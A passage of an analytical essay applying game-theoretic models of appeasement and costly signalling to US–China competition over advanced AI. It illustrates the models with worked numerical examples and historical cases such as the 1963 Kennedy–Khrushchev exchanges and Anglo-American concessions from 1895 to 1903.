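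If the government concedes everything at once, it loses 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50 on average. If it concedes one part first, there is a 40 percent chance that the rival stops there and the government loses only 10. If the rival asks for more, the government can rule out the most modest aims, and the chance that the rival's aims are unlimited rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Fighting at this point would mean a further loss of 80, while conceding the other part would mean an average loss of 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60, so the government concedes again. The average loss under this plan is 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46, compared with 50 for conceding everything at once and 60 for standing firm from the start.

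If the rival's further demand had raised the chance of unlimited aims above 0.7, the government should have stopped conceding, because it would have lost more by conceding again than the 80 it would lose by fighting. The plan also depends on how fast the government is losing strength. If each round of delay added 50 to the losses from war instead of 20, the government would lose 64 on average by conceding in steps, and should stand firm at once. The two options break even at an increase of about 43 per round. A gradual decline therefore leaves time to test a rival with small concessions, but a rapid shift in AI capability might not.

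This reasoning assumes that a rival with unlimited aims always asks for more. But if the rival is growing stronger, it may do better to take the first part of the concession, act satisfied, and wait until it has more power. The government would then learn little from the rival's good behaviour. It learns more if the rival has some reason to hurry, such as a leader who will soon retire or a lead that others are about to close.

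The third purpose is to buy time. According to *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, an article in *International Security*, scholars have traditionally seen Britain's concessions to Hitler as a naive attempt to satisfy his grievances. The article defines appeasement more broadly, as sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term. This includes concessions by a government that expects war and wants to delay it. In the last row of the table, such a government should concede no matter how small the chance that the rival's aims are limited.

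But a state that makes concessions to gain time has to benefit from the delay. The declining state in Powell's model loses by waiting, so only the chance of avoiding war altogether can justify a delay. A country that is behind in AI might expect to gain from a delay if it could use the time to copy the leader's methods or secure its military networks. The leader might accept the same delay because it expects to extend its lead. They could agree easily, although at least one of them would probably be wrong about who benefits. If the leader realised that its lead was shrinking, it would have the usual motive for preventive war.

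### Several challengers and limited resources

Powell's model has only one rival, but in practice a government that gives way to one country has to consider what others will conclude. Treisman traces this worry back to ancient Athens. In Thucydides's account, Pericles warned the Athenians not to accept a Spartan ultimatum, because the Spartans would think they had yielded out of fear and would at once demand something greater.

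In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, formalized the argument with a model of a chain store that has branches in many towns. The store loses money in any town where it fights a price war against a new competitor. But if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store enjoys price wars, it can make more money overall by fighting the early ones, because giving way would show later competitors that it doesn't enjoy them.

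Treisman builds a small version of this game and then adds a limit on resources. Suppose an empire collects a tribute of 15 from each of two provinces, East and West. East decides whether to refuse to pay, and if it refuses, the empire decides whether to fight. West watches and then faces the same choice. A fight costs each side 10. A strong empire recovers the tribute by fighting, but a weak one recovers nothing. The provinces think there is a 70 percent chance that the empire is strong.

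With unlimited resources, even a weak empire should fight if East refuses. It loses 10, but West still thinks the empire is probably strong. If West refuses too, it faces a 70 percent chance of losing 25 (the tribute plus losses from the fight), or 17.5 on average, so it prefers to pay the 15. The weak empire ends up 5 ahead. If it gave way to East, West would take this as proof of weakness and refuse as well. East can predict that the empire would fight, so it pays and there is no fight.

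Now suppose that fighting East exhausts the empire so much that it could recover only 7.5 from West. Even a strong empire would not spend 10 to get 7.5, and West knows this, so West refuses. A strong empire that fights East therefore makes 15 − 10 = 5 and gets nothing from West. If it lets East go, it keeps its strength and West still faces a 70 percent chance of a losing fight, so the empire collects 15 from West. A weak empire can collect 15 the same way. Because both kinds of empire give way to East, the concession doesn't help West tell whether the empire is strong or weak.

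With these numbers, this works only if the tribute is between 10 and about 23. If it were lower, no empire would fight for it, and if it were higher, West would rather risk a fight. The provinces must also start out believing that the empire is more likely to be strong than weak, so a state that everyone already considers weak cannot protect itself this way. In a version where the empire sets the tribute, Treisman finds that the more willing future challengers are to fight, the more reason the empire may have to give way now. Even before any challenge, it should also demand less from those with less to lose from a fight.

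Treisman's historical example of the opposite policy is Habsburg Spain. In the early 1600s the Duke of Lerma made peace with England, signed a truce with the Dutch and arranged a marriage alliance with France. The ministers who replaced him in 1618 cared more about prestige. One of them, Olivares, warned that losing Milan, Flanders or Germany would bring down the rest of the empire. Spain sent troops to Bohemia and then fought over the succession in Mantua. These displays of resolve did not frighten the Dutch, who declined to renew the truce in 1621. Funding for Spain's forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks, capturing the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. Catalonia and Portugal rebelled in 1640. Spain also suffered droughts, plagues and economic depression, so it is hard to say how much its foreign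 policy contributed to its decline, and Treisman offers the case only as an illustration.

Unlike Powell's argument, Treisman's does not depend on the rival's aims being unknown. A government might concede to a state that it knows will make further demands, because conceding keeps the government strong enough to deter others. But each demand has to be limited, since Treisman agrees with Powell that conceding is never rational if the rival means to destroy the state in one round. Conceding a decisive strategic advantage in AI could amount to being destroyed in one round. The argument also assumes that resisting one challenger uses up resources needed against the next. This is plausible for troops and money, but less so for an AI lead, which a government could probably keep while it resisted a demand elsewhere.

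### What do others conclude from a concession?

*The Study of Appeasement in International Relations* (DiMuccio, 1998) criticizes politicians, journalists and even many scholars for ignoring the research on appeasement and relying on the view that took hold after Britain's failure in the 1930s. The research gives reasons to doubt that concessions always do great damage to a state's reputation, though it does not settle how much damage they do.

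Treisman reports that scholars, including Paul Huth, have found only sketchy evidence that states which decline to fight gain a reputation for weakness. All the great powers have backed out of confrontations at times. Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela in 1895–96, yet France still backed down when it confronted Britain at Fashoda, in the Sudan, in 1898. Some critics, such as Jonathan Mercer, attribute the weak link between conceding and reputation to the psychology of observers. Treisman thinks that even fully rational observers may learn little from a concession, because they take account of the stakes and the cost of fighting. If a resolute state would also have conceded, the concession does not show that a state is irresolute.

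On this view, if the United States conceded to a nuclear-armed North Korea, other countries could not infer that it would give way to a state without nuclear weapons. Leaving Vietnam should have done little harm to American credibility, because the war had become so expensive that almost any sensible government would have left. Margaret Thatcher had a better argument when she said that abandoning the Falklands might prompt challenges in Gibraltar or Belize, since the stakes there were similar. A government that concedes on AI would therefore damage its reputation least if outsiders could see why the case was unusual.

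Adversaries may draw the wrong conclusion from a concession. After the bombing of the marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, the United States withdrew from Lebanon. Osama bin Laden cited the withdrawal in 1996 as a sign of American softness, and Saddam Hussein mentioned the bombing in a speech in early 1990, a few months before he invaded Kuwait. Treisman replies that Lebanon produces little oil while the Gulf states produce a great deal, so if Saddam inferred that Washington would not fight for Kuwait, he misread the stakes. Even so, a state that is attacked because of a misreading still has to fight. Soviet leaders seem to have drawn no such lesson. Treisman accepts that his theory often allows both firmness and concession under the same conditions, and that explaining which one occurs may require psychology.

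The fear of looking weak matters even if it is exaggerated, because it affects what governments will agree to. States usually make coercive threats against much weaker countries, yet the threats often fail. To explain this, Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that the target considers the damage to its reputation as well as the value of what it would hand over. A challenger that recognised this could get even a target worried about its reputation to agree, by asking for less or offering a side payment. But Sechser argues that military strength adds to the information problems that lead challengers to misjudge the damage.

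Suppose the government in the original threshold example also expects conceding to do 15 worth of damage to its reputation. The loss from conceding is then 35, and the government needs to be at least 75 percent sure that the rival's aims are limited, instead of 60 percent. A side payment worth 15 would bring the threshold back down to 60 percent. A rival with limited aims should be willing to make such a payment if its demand is worth more to it than the payment. An American government that insisted on strict limits on Chinese AI without offering anything in return might provoke a refusal, even if Beijing could accept the limits themselves.

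A strong state also has trouble convincing others that its demands will stop. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises of restraint less so, and that powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint. The evidence comes from a survey experiment in which American citizens considered a hypothetical dispute with China, and leaders with access to intelligence might reason differently. Still, the argument fits the commitment problem a country with a growing lead in AI would face.

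### Concessions that make the rival stronger

Conceding a source of strength can lead to further demands even if it doesn't hurt the conceding state's reputation. An essay in Russia in Global Affairs gives this as one reason why appeasing a rising power rarely works.

In Fearon's 1996 model, a state can concede all of its territory, a little at a time, to avoid war. Two states divide a territory, and each state's share determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. Suppose a war would cost the conceding state as much as the whole territory is worth in one round, and each state values the next round at 90 percent of the present one. If territory had no effect on military strength, the other state could demand an extra 10 percent of it, once, and the conceding state would agree. If instead each extra percentage point of territory adds a percentage point to the chance of winning,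 the conceding state will give up only 1 percent of the territory per round, because it knows that each loss will weaken it. But the other state can repeat the demand every round. After ten rounds the conceding state has lost the same 10 percent, and if it began with half the territory, it has nothing left after fifty.

A state that expects to grow weaker is more stubborn at each step, but its stubbornness does not save it in the end. A policy of small concessions can still look successful for a long time if it is judged only by whether it has kept the peace.

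Concessions that strengthen the rival do not always end this way. If an extra point of territory adds only half a point to the chance of winning, the demands in this example stop when the other state holds 70 percent. By then the conceding state has less to give up, but it is still strong enough that fighting would be no worse than living with its share. International relations scholars call this defence dominance. Under offence dominance, where small gains in territory bring large gains in strength, a state that starts out clearly ahead gradually eliminates the other or nearly does. Fearon shows that this pattern holds under many rules for who makes the offers, as long as either state can choose to fight.

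Some concessions cannot be made in small steps. A government can sell a rival a few more chips each year, but if it hands over the complete files of an advanced AI system, it cannot easily take part of them back. Fearon finds that when concessions come only in fixed units, a state that cares enough about the future will fight rather than give up even the smallest unit to a dissatisfied rival. In his model, this happens when power is moderately out of balance. It does not happen when the two sides are roughly equal, because neither is dissatisfied enough to fight over the division, or when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, because the division already reflects its strength.

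The practical response to Fearon's problem is to concede things that the rival values but cannot turn into strength. In the example, the state would give up ten times as much in one round if the thing conceded did not affect the military balance. Such concessions may be hard to find in AI, where income pays for more computing power and access to a system can help engineers build the next one. If better AI also speeds up AI research, a small gain in capability could lead to a larger one later, much as a small gain in territory does under offence dominance. Advance notice of a new policy or a seat on a standards body seems safer to concede, but a rival worried about its survival may not consider such concessions enough.

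## Can a state or company prove that its intentions are peaceful?

A government deciding whether to concede has to estimate how likely it is that its rival's aims are limited. A rival whose aims really are limited wants to raise that estimate. Saying that its aims are limited does not help much, but taking an action that a rival with broader aims would be less willing to take might.

Suppose two states each want others to trust them. A benign state would gain 50 units from lasting cooperation, and a predatory one would gain 20 by winning trust and then abusing it. If a gesture of goodwill requires giving up 10, both states make it and outsiders learn nothing. If it requires giving up 60, neither does. If it requires giving up 30, the benign state still gains 20 overall but the predatory state loses 10, so only the benign state makes the gesture. Outsiders can tell the two apart whenever the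 gesture requires giving up between 20 and 50.

A gesture can show that a state is benign only if a predator would not give up as much to make it. AI could remove that difference. Suppose a benign state would give up no more than 50 to prove its intentions. If a predator could use the time that trust gives it to build a decisive strategic advantage, it might gain 200, and it would give up as much as 200 to look benign. It could then match any gesture the benign state would make. The same problem arises whenever the predator's gain exceeds 50, so it can occur well short of world domination.

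### Taking a risk to build trust

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. In his model, the rivals deal with each other twice. A state that cooperates in the first round gives the other side a chance to exploit it, and its willingness to take that risk is the signal.

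In the example above, suppose a state takes a first step towards its rival. A benign rival responds in kind, and the state gets its 50 (or 20 if the state is a predator). A hostile rival exploits the step, and the state takes a loss. Whether the step is worth taking depends on the size of the loss and on the state's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the rival being benign.

| Loss if the rival exploits the step | A benign state steps forward if its trust is above | A predator that gains 20 does so above | A predator that gains 200 does so above |
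|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 33% | 5% |
| 30 | 38% | 60% | 13% |
| 50 | 50% | 71% | 20% |

If trust is 30 percent, a benign state will risk 10 but a predator that gains 20 will not, so taking the small risk is evidence of benign intentions. Neither will risk 30. If trust is 55 percent, both will risk 10, but only the benign state will risk 30, so only the larger risk distinguishes them. The size of the step therefore has to fit the level of trust, and distrustful rivals should start small. If AI raises the predator's gain to 200 (last column), the predator is more willing than the benign state to take any of these risks, which is the reverse of Kydd's condition.

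Some scholars argue that benign states should always be able to find a step of the right size. Offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about one another, disagree. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) reports laboratory experiments testing Kydd's model. The results strongly support the direction of the effects the model predicts. This is evidence against the view that signals are useless, but a signal can shift beliefs in the right direction without shifting them enough for two governments to cooperate.

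### Restraint as information

Charles Glaser treats military policy as evidence of a state's motives. In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), he distinguishes states that want only security from "greedy" states, which want to expand for other reasons. A security-seeking state loses fairly little by giving up weapons that are useful mainly for attack, while a greedy state loses the means to expand. Restraint therefore gives observers reason to think a state is not greedy. An arms build-up can make a state look greedy, which worsens the security dilemma.

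Showing peaceful intentions through restraint works best if observers can tell the means of attack from the means of defence, and if defence is easy enough that restraint does not leave a state exposed. AI makes the first condition hard to meet. For example, Washington could tell software makers about every flaw the American system finds in their products, which would give up a means of attack that a greedy state would want to keep. But Beijing could not tell whether Washington had reported every flaw, and the system would still exist.

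Sebastian Rosato extended his earlier pessimism in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), arguing that what outsiders can observe usually fits both benign and hostile aims. David Edelstein argues in *Over the Horizon* (2017) that a rising state may not have formed its long-term intentions yet. Established powers often cooperate with a rising state anyway, because they care more about the near future and can put off the question of what it will eventually want.

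Kydd and Glaser's argument does not require observers to be certain. In the opening example, a gesture costing 30 proved that a state was benign, but only because everyone knew what a predator stood to gain. Suppose an observer starts at even odds and thinks that half of all predators would gain 200 rather than 20. Every benign state and half of the predators make the gesture, so seeing it should raise the observer's estimate that the state is benign from 50 to 67 percent. This is consistent with both Kydd and Glaser's claim that the observer can learn something and Rosato's claim that it cannot be confident. In the threshold example from the previous section, 67 percent was enough to justify a concession when a later conflict would cost 100, but the government needed 96 percent when a later conflict would cost 1,000.

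### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. A state incurs a *sunk cost* now and cannot recover it. It also incurs a *reducible cost* now, but can recover some or all of it by doing what it said it would do. It incurs *installment costs* later, whatever it does. A state that *ties its hands* incurs a cost later, and only if it breaks its word.

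Most real signals combine several of these kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a base in Europe, is an installment cost. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Quek counts this as a reducible cost because the evacuation would have lowered American losses in the war Kennedy was threatening.

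Quek's examples are mostly threats. Patell and Guest apply the same four costs to a promise that the United States would not trample other countries if AI gave it the power to do so. They see two problems that affect all four. The *power-shift problem* is that the cost has to be large even for a future United States that is far stronger and richer than it is now. A fine of $100 billion would hurt today, but might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. The *type-shift problem* is that a country's aims can change as its power does, so a signal that is accurate today may not stay accurate.

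Sunk costs fail to prove peaceful intentions even if a state's aims never change. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that is not reassured attacks. If the United States would lose 50 in the war, a restrained United States would spend up to 50 on reassurance to avoid it. An aggressive one would avoid the war and then gain, say, 200 from domination, so it would spend up to 250. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. The same is true if domination is worth only 20, since the aggressive state would still spend up to 70.

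This result depends partly on assuming that the restrained state gains nothing from peace except the absence of war. If that state also gained 50 from cooperation, it would accept a loss of up to 100 to show its intentions, and a loss of 80 would distinguish it from an aggressor that gained 20 from domination. But an aggressor that gained 200 would again accept a larger loss than the restrained state would. Installment costs have the same weakness, because a state that plans to dominate its rivals can keep bearing them until it is ready.

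States seem to avoid pure sunk costs. Altman and Quek (2024) looked for real examples and found almost no clear-cut ones. They argue that states would rather spend the money on improving their chances in a war, or on paying some of its costs in advance. Both help make a threat believable, but a state that did either while professing peace would probably alarm its rival.

Tying hands, by contrast, can succeed without revealing anything about a state's aims. If the United States would lose more than 200 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive president would keep it. Both kinds of America would then make the promise, so Beijing would not learn which kind it faced, but it would not need to know. A penalty that large is hard to find. Leaders who break public promises can lose votes and foreign goodwill, but American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary,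 particularly if the country gained from it. Foreign governments can punish a state only if it will need them later, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because ruling the world as a hated tyrant may be less attractive than leading it as a prosperous and admired country, but they doubt that this would be enough.

Businesses can sometimes supply part of the penalty for breaking an agreement. According to *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, leaders with cooperative aims can reveal them just by announcing that they intend to cooperate, provided that firms under intense competition respond by making expensive changes. A leader who then broke the agreement would presumably leave those firms with the losses. For example, American chip makers that had built factories to serve China under an AI agreement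 would lose money if the agreement ended, so they would lobby to keep it. Their losses would give a president a reason to keep an ordinary trade bargain, but would matter much less if breaking the agreement offered a chance at permanent dominance.

Companies can also send costly signals. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies Quek's four costs to AI. One of its examples is Anthropic, which had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but did not release it until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By waiting, Anthropic gave up customers and publicity that a company that cared only about winning would have been reluctant to lose. The delay is decent evidence of what Anthropic's managers wanted at the time. But a company may also delay a product because the product is not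 ready, its managers may change their minds when competitors catch up, and its sacrifices do not bind its government.

### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest propose several measures that would not need new technology. They expect each to be weak alone, but hope that several together might be convincing.

The simplest way for a state to try to show that its intentions are peaceful is regular diplomacy. Private assurances prove little, because a hostile state can give them as easily as a peaceful one. But repeated meetings would let Beijing notice if US aims began to change, and let Washington find out whether Beijing believed American assurances.

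They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents where developers set out how an AI system should behave. A system that followed such a document would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. Officials could make the rule harder to remove by requiring a public process for changing it and by auditing any use of a version without it. However, developers cannot yet train systems to follow a specification reliably, so the rule would be a weak constraint.

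A president could also appoint officials with a record of caring about sovereignty to the posts that oversee secret weapons. The Pentagon runs its most sensitive projects as Special Access Programs, and for some of them the defence secretary can restrict reports to a handful of members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest would end that exemption for weapons derived from AI. They would also give Congress more say over the use of force, which would require careful drafting. In 2011 and 2018 the executive branch argued that air strikes on Libya and Syria did not need advance approval from Congress. A bill introduced in 2014 would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Covert operations raise a similar problem, because the law lets a president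 delay telling Congress about them or tell only a few of its leaders.

Beijing may find these safeguards less reassuring than Americans would. They work only if Congress would object to an attack that promised a quick and total victory. They could also backfire if, for example, a new rule on AI-derived weapons led Beijing to conclude that such weapons were close.

Stronger measures, which Patell and Guest call *foreclosure guarantees*, would remove a state's option of trampling its rivals. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities, or that followed a rule never to use them, even if the president ordered it. Rivals who were sure the guarantee would hold would not need to know what the United States wanted. But they would have to check every powerful system they knew about and also rule out secret ones. An AI system with no military skills might still help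 scientists invent something the armed forces could use, and a system that followed the rule might help build a successor that did not. Engineers could try to make each generation pass the rule on to the next, but a rule that nobody could remove would be dangerous if it turned out to contain a mistake.

An *escrow* is the most developed of Patell and Guest's speculative ideas, and the one that makes most use of reducible costs. The United States would place something valuable with a third party and lose the deposit if it broke its promise. If it got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could attack after that date, so Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely with no end date, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

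The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which raises the power-shift problem again. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, or including things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. A United States strong enough to dominate China might also be able to take back its chips, though the host could make this harder by destroying them at the first sign of an attack. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today, and do not claim that it should.

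Two other speculative devices are *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and *automatic degradation*, which would disable important American assets if America struck first. Both would require a machine to determine who had attacked whom, and each side would have a reason to deceive it. A lock that only stopped a missile from working over another country's territory would be easier to trust, because it would need only the missile's location.

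### Does an adversary's uncertainty make restraint easier?

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to prove to an adversary that is sure the United States will gain, and wants to use, a decisive strategic advantage, but easier if the adversary has doubts.

Their own model allows a rough test of this. The adversary holds back if the chance of being trampled is no greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being trampled. In the first section's example, Beijing put the chance at one in eight, and an American measure reduced it to one in twenty. The measure would prevent a war if Beijing thought being trampled was between 8 and 20 times as bad as the war. Below that range Beijing would not have attacked anyway, and above it Beijing would attack despite the measure. This range applies if an attack is certain to stop the American programme. If an attack would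 work only half the time, the range would be 16 to 40.

So the claim holds within limits, which are likely to tighten. The one-in-eight risk was the product of three chances of one half: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, and that it would then trample China. The measure cut only the third chance, from 0.5 to 0.2, which lowered the overall risk to one in twenty. If mounting evidence made Beijing sure of the first two, the risk would rise to one in five, and Washington would have to cut the third chance to 0.05 to bring it back to one in twenty. Modest reassurance is therefore most likely to work early, while a decisive advantage still seems remote. A government that waits until its rival is frightened will need to offer far more reassurance.

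Measures that draw attention to the danger could cancel their own benefit. If new rules on AI weapons cut the third chance to 0.2 but led Beijing to raise each of the others from 0.5 to 0.8, the overall risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 13 percent, slightly higher than before. Patell and Guest recognise this possibility but expect the benefit to outweigh it, because a change in procedure is weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near.

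A new government may also not share its predecessor's peaceful intentions. If each of the next three American administrations had a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive, the chance that at least one would is about 14 percent, which is too high if Beijing would tolerate only a 10 percent chance of trampling. This matters less if Beijing expects to catch up within a few years, because American restraint then has to last only that long.

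Attacks that would do the attacker little harm are the hardest to prevent in this way. A nuclear war might be nearly as bad for China as being trampled, in which case Beijing would hold back without reassurance. But if sabotaging American data centres would harm China only a hundredth as much as being trampled, even a 5 percent risk of being trampled would justify the sabotage. Showing restraint to reassure a rival might then prevent few wars and little sabotage, unless the rival thinks it could fight a preventive war with bearable losses.

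### How people read signals

In these models, everyone who sees a signal understands it the same way. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares this assumption with how governments judged intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany, and the Carter and Reagan administrations facing the Soviet Union. She found that intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to count. Leaders relied more on vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting the other side, and interpreted it through what they already believed. Neville Chamberlain left his first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938, thinking he could rely on Hitler's word. If Yarhi-Milo is right, Chinese analysts might closely study a change to American rules on secret weapons, while Chinese leaders paid more attention to how the American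 president behaved at a summit.

Experiments suggest that costly threats affect what people believe. In a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both sunk costs and tied hands shaped how leaders and the public judged a state's resolve (*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*).

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. The signal's cost to Country X was 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

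| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made a threat more credible only when X could get it back by following through. This is mildly encouraging for escrow, which uses the same kind of cost. For the other three kinds, a cost of 2 did no better than a cost of 0, perhaps because a small cost suggests that the sender was unwilling to pay more. But the threats at cost 0 were logically equivalent, and their ratings still ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. In three of the four experiments, raising the cost from 0 to 10 had a smaller effect than that gap, so the wording seems to have mattered a great deal.

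Senders may also overrate their own signals. In three earlier experiments, reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek found that players with high resolve were more likely to pay a cost they could not recover, but the receivers did not back down as the senders expected. A government that made an expensive gesture of goodwill might likewise assume it had made its point and take the lack of a response as proof of hostility.

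None of these experiments tested reassurance, which seems to be harder. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of its conciliatory ones. A state would therefore have to do more to gain trust than to lose it.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The experiments tested whether costly signals changed what people thought of Iran. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most, so the signals widened disagreement about Iran.

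A reassuring act by a rival can deepen disagreement within a government about that rival's intentions. Suppose one official thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rival is benign, and another puts it at 30 percent. They then see an act that a benign state is three times as likely to perform as a hostile one. If both take it at face value, their estimates should rise to 82 and 56 percent, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 26. If the more suspicious official dismisses it as a trick, the gap widens to 52 points, and the government may be no closer to agreeing on a policy.

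Discussion within a government may not correct this. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived. The first impression may therefore matter more than any later signal. Most of these studies asked American citizens to make judgements with nothing at stake, and Chinese officials might respond differently. But the studies offer little evidence that the most frightened officials will be the easiest to reassure.

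### Small steps in sequence

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for distrustful rivals to start easing tension, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state announces that it wants to reduce tension, then takes a small conciliatory step on a date it has given in advance. It invites the other side to respond but does not make the step conditional on a response. It keeps taking small steps for a while even if the other side does nothing, takes larger ones if the other side joins in, and resists firmly if the other side tries to take advantage. At every stage it keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate.

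This fits the table on trust. A state at 30 percent trust can justify risking 10, and if the rival's response raises the state's trust to 55 percent, it can justify risking 30. A series of steps also gives a suspicious government several chances to notice that it was wrong. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) models rivals that gradually learn about each other in this way, though conflict can also spiral or trap the two sides permanently.

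The best-known test came in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. On 10 June, in a speech at American University, President Kennedy called for a new attitude towards the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming Western radio broadcasts. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, welcomed the speech and said his country would stop producing strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and in October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. The exchange had slowed by the time he was assassinated in November.

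The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that the episode supported the idea that small unilateral gestures can set off a chain of responses. The order of events fits, but the missile crisis had frightened both leaders, the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China and had its own reasons to want calmer relations with the West, and negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958. Some of the steps also required little sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before, and missiles were already making bombers less important. By Kydd's reasoning, gestures that required so little sacrifice should have revealed little about either side's long-term aims. They may have worked because each government only wanted to know whether the other was ready for a limited bargain, and a prompt response was reasonable evidence of that.

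Prompt responses can also be misleading. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a tradeoff between getting a rival to cooperate now and building trust for later. If a state rewards every friendly act and punishes every hostile one, even a predatory rival has good reason to behave well, so its good behaviour reveals little about its intentions. Osgood's method reduces this problem at the start, when the first state acts without waiting for a reward, but it returns once both sides are exchanging favours.

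AI rivals could copy the form of the 1963 exchange fairly easily. Washington might publish a method for testing dangerous systems, Beijing might answer with its own, and each might then give notice before starting a very large training run. Osgood's requirement that no step weaken the ability to retaliate would be harder to meet. Kennedy could make his gestures because thousands of nuclear weapons would still have protected the United States if he had misjudged Khrushchev. A government that believed a six-month delay in AI would leave it permanently at a rival's mercy would have no such protection, and might see even a short pause as too large a first step.

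## What happened when states made concessions to rivals whose aims were unclear?

Over a few months in 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged small concessions. Other governments have made, or nearly made, much larger ones to rivals whose aims were unclear. Between 1895 and 1903 Britain gave way to the United States across the Western Hemisphere. In 1912 it tried and failed to reach a deal with Germany, and in 1938 it helped Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. From 1985 to 1990 the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev gave up much of its military position in Europe.

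### Britain and the United States, 1895–1903

Britain and Venezuela had disputed the border between Venezuela and the colony of British Guiana for half a century. In July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain accept arbitration and claimed that the United States was "practically sovereign" on the continent. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused. In December President Cleveland asked Congress to fund an American commission to decide the border, and said the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it.

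British leaders knew that the American navy was far smaller than their own, but also that American industry was growing fast and that Canada would be hard to defend. They did not know how far American demands would go, since Olney's claim could have covered Canada too. American officials suspected that Britain was using the dispute to get control of the mouth of the Orinoco River. Then in January 1896 Kaiser Wilhelm II publicly congratulated the president of the Transvaal on defeating a raid from British territory, which gave the British a more pressing rival.

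The cabinet overruled Salisbury that month, and Britain agreed to arbitration before the end of the year. It conceded a point of principle but little land. The terms protected territory that either side had held for fifty years, and in 1899 the arbitrators awarded Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed area. The later concessions were larger. In 1901 Britain surrendered its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America. In 1903 a panel of three Americans, two Canadians and an English judge ruled on the border between Alaska and Canada. The judge sided with the Americans, and the Canadians refused to sign.

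The United States did return some favours. According to a New York Journal of Books review of Kathleen Burk's *The Lion and the Eagle*, it refrained from condemning Britain for the Boer War, and Britain supported the American annexation of the Philippines. But American demands kept coming, and President Theodore Roosevelt sent troops to Alaska while the border was in dispute. A British official in early 1903 could have argued that each concession had brought on the next demand, as the deterrence model predicts. He would have been right about the pattern, but the demands stayed within the Western Hemisphere, the United States did not use its gains against Britain, and the Royal Navy could bring ships home to face Germany.

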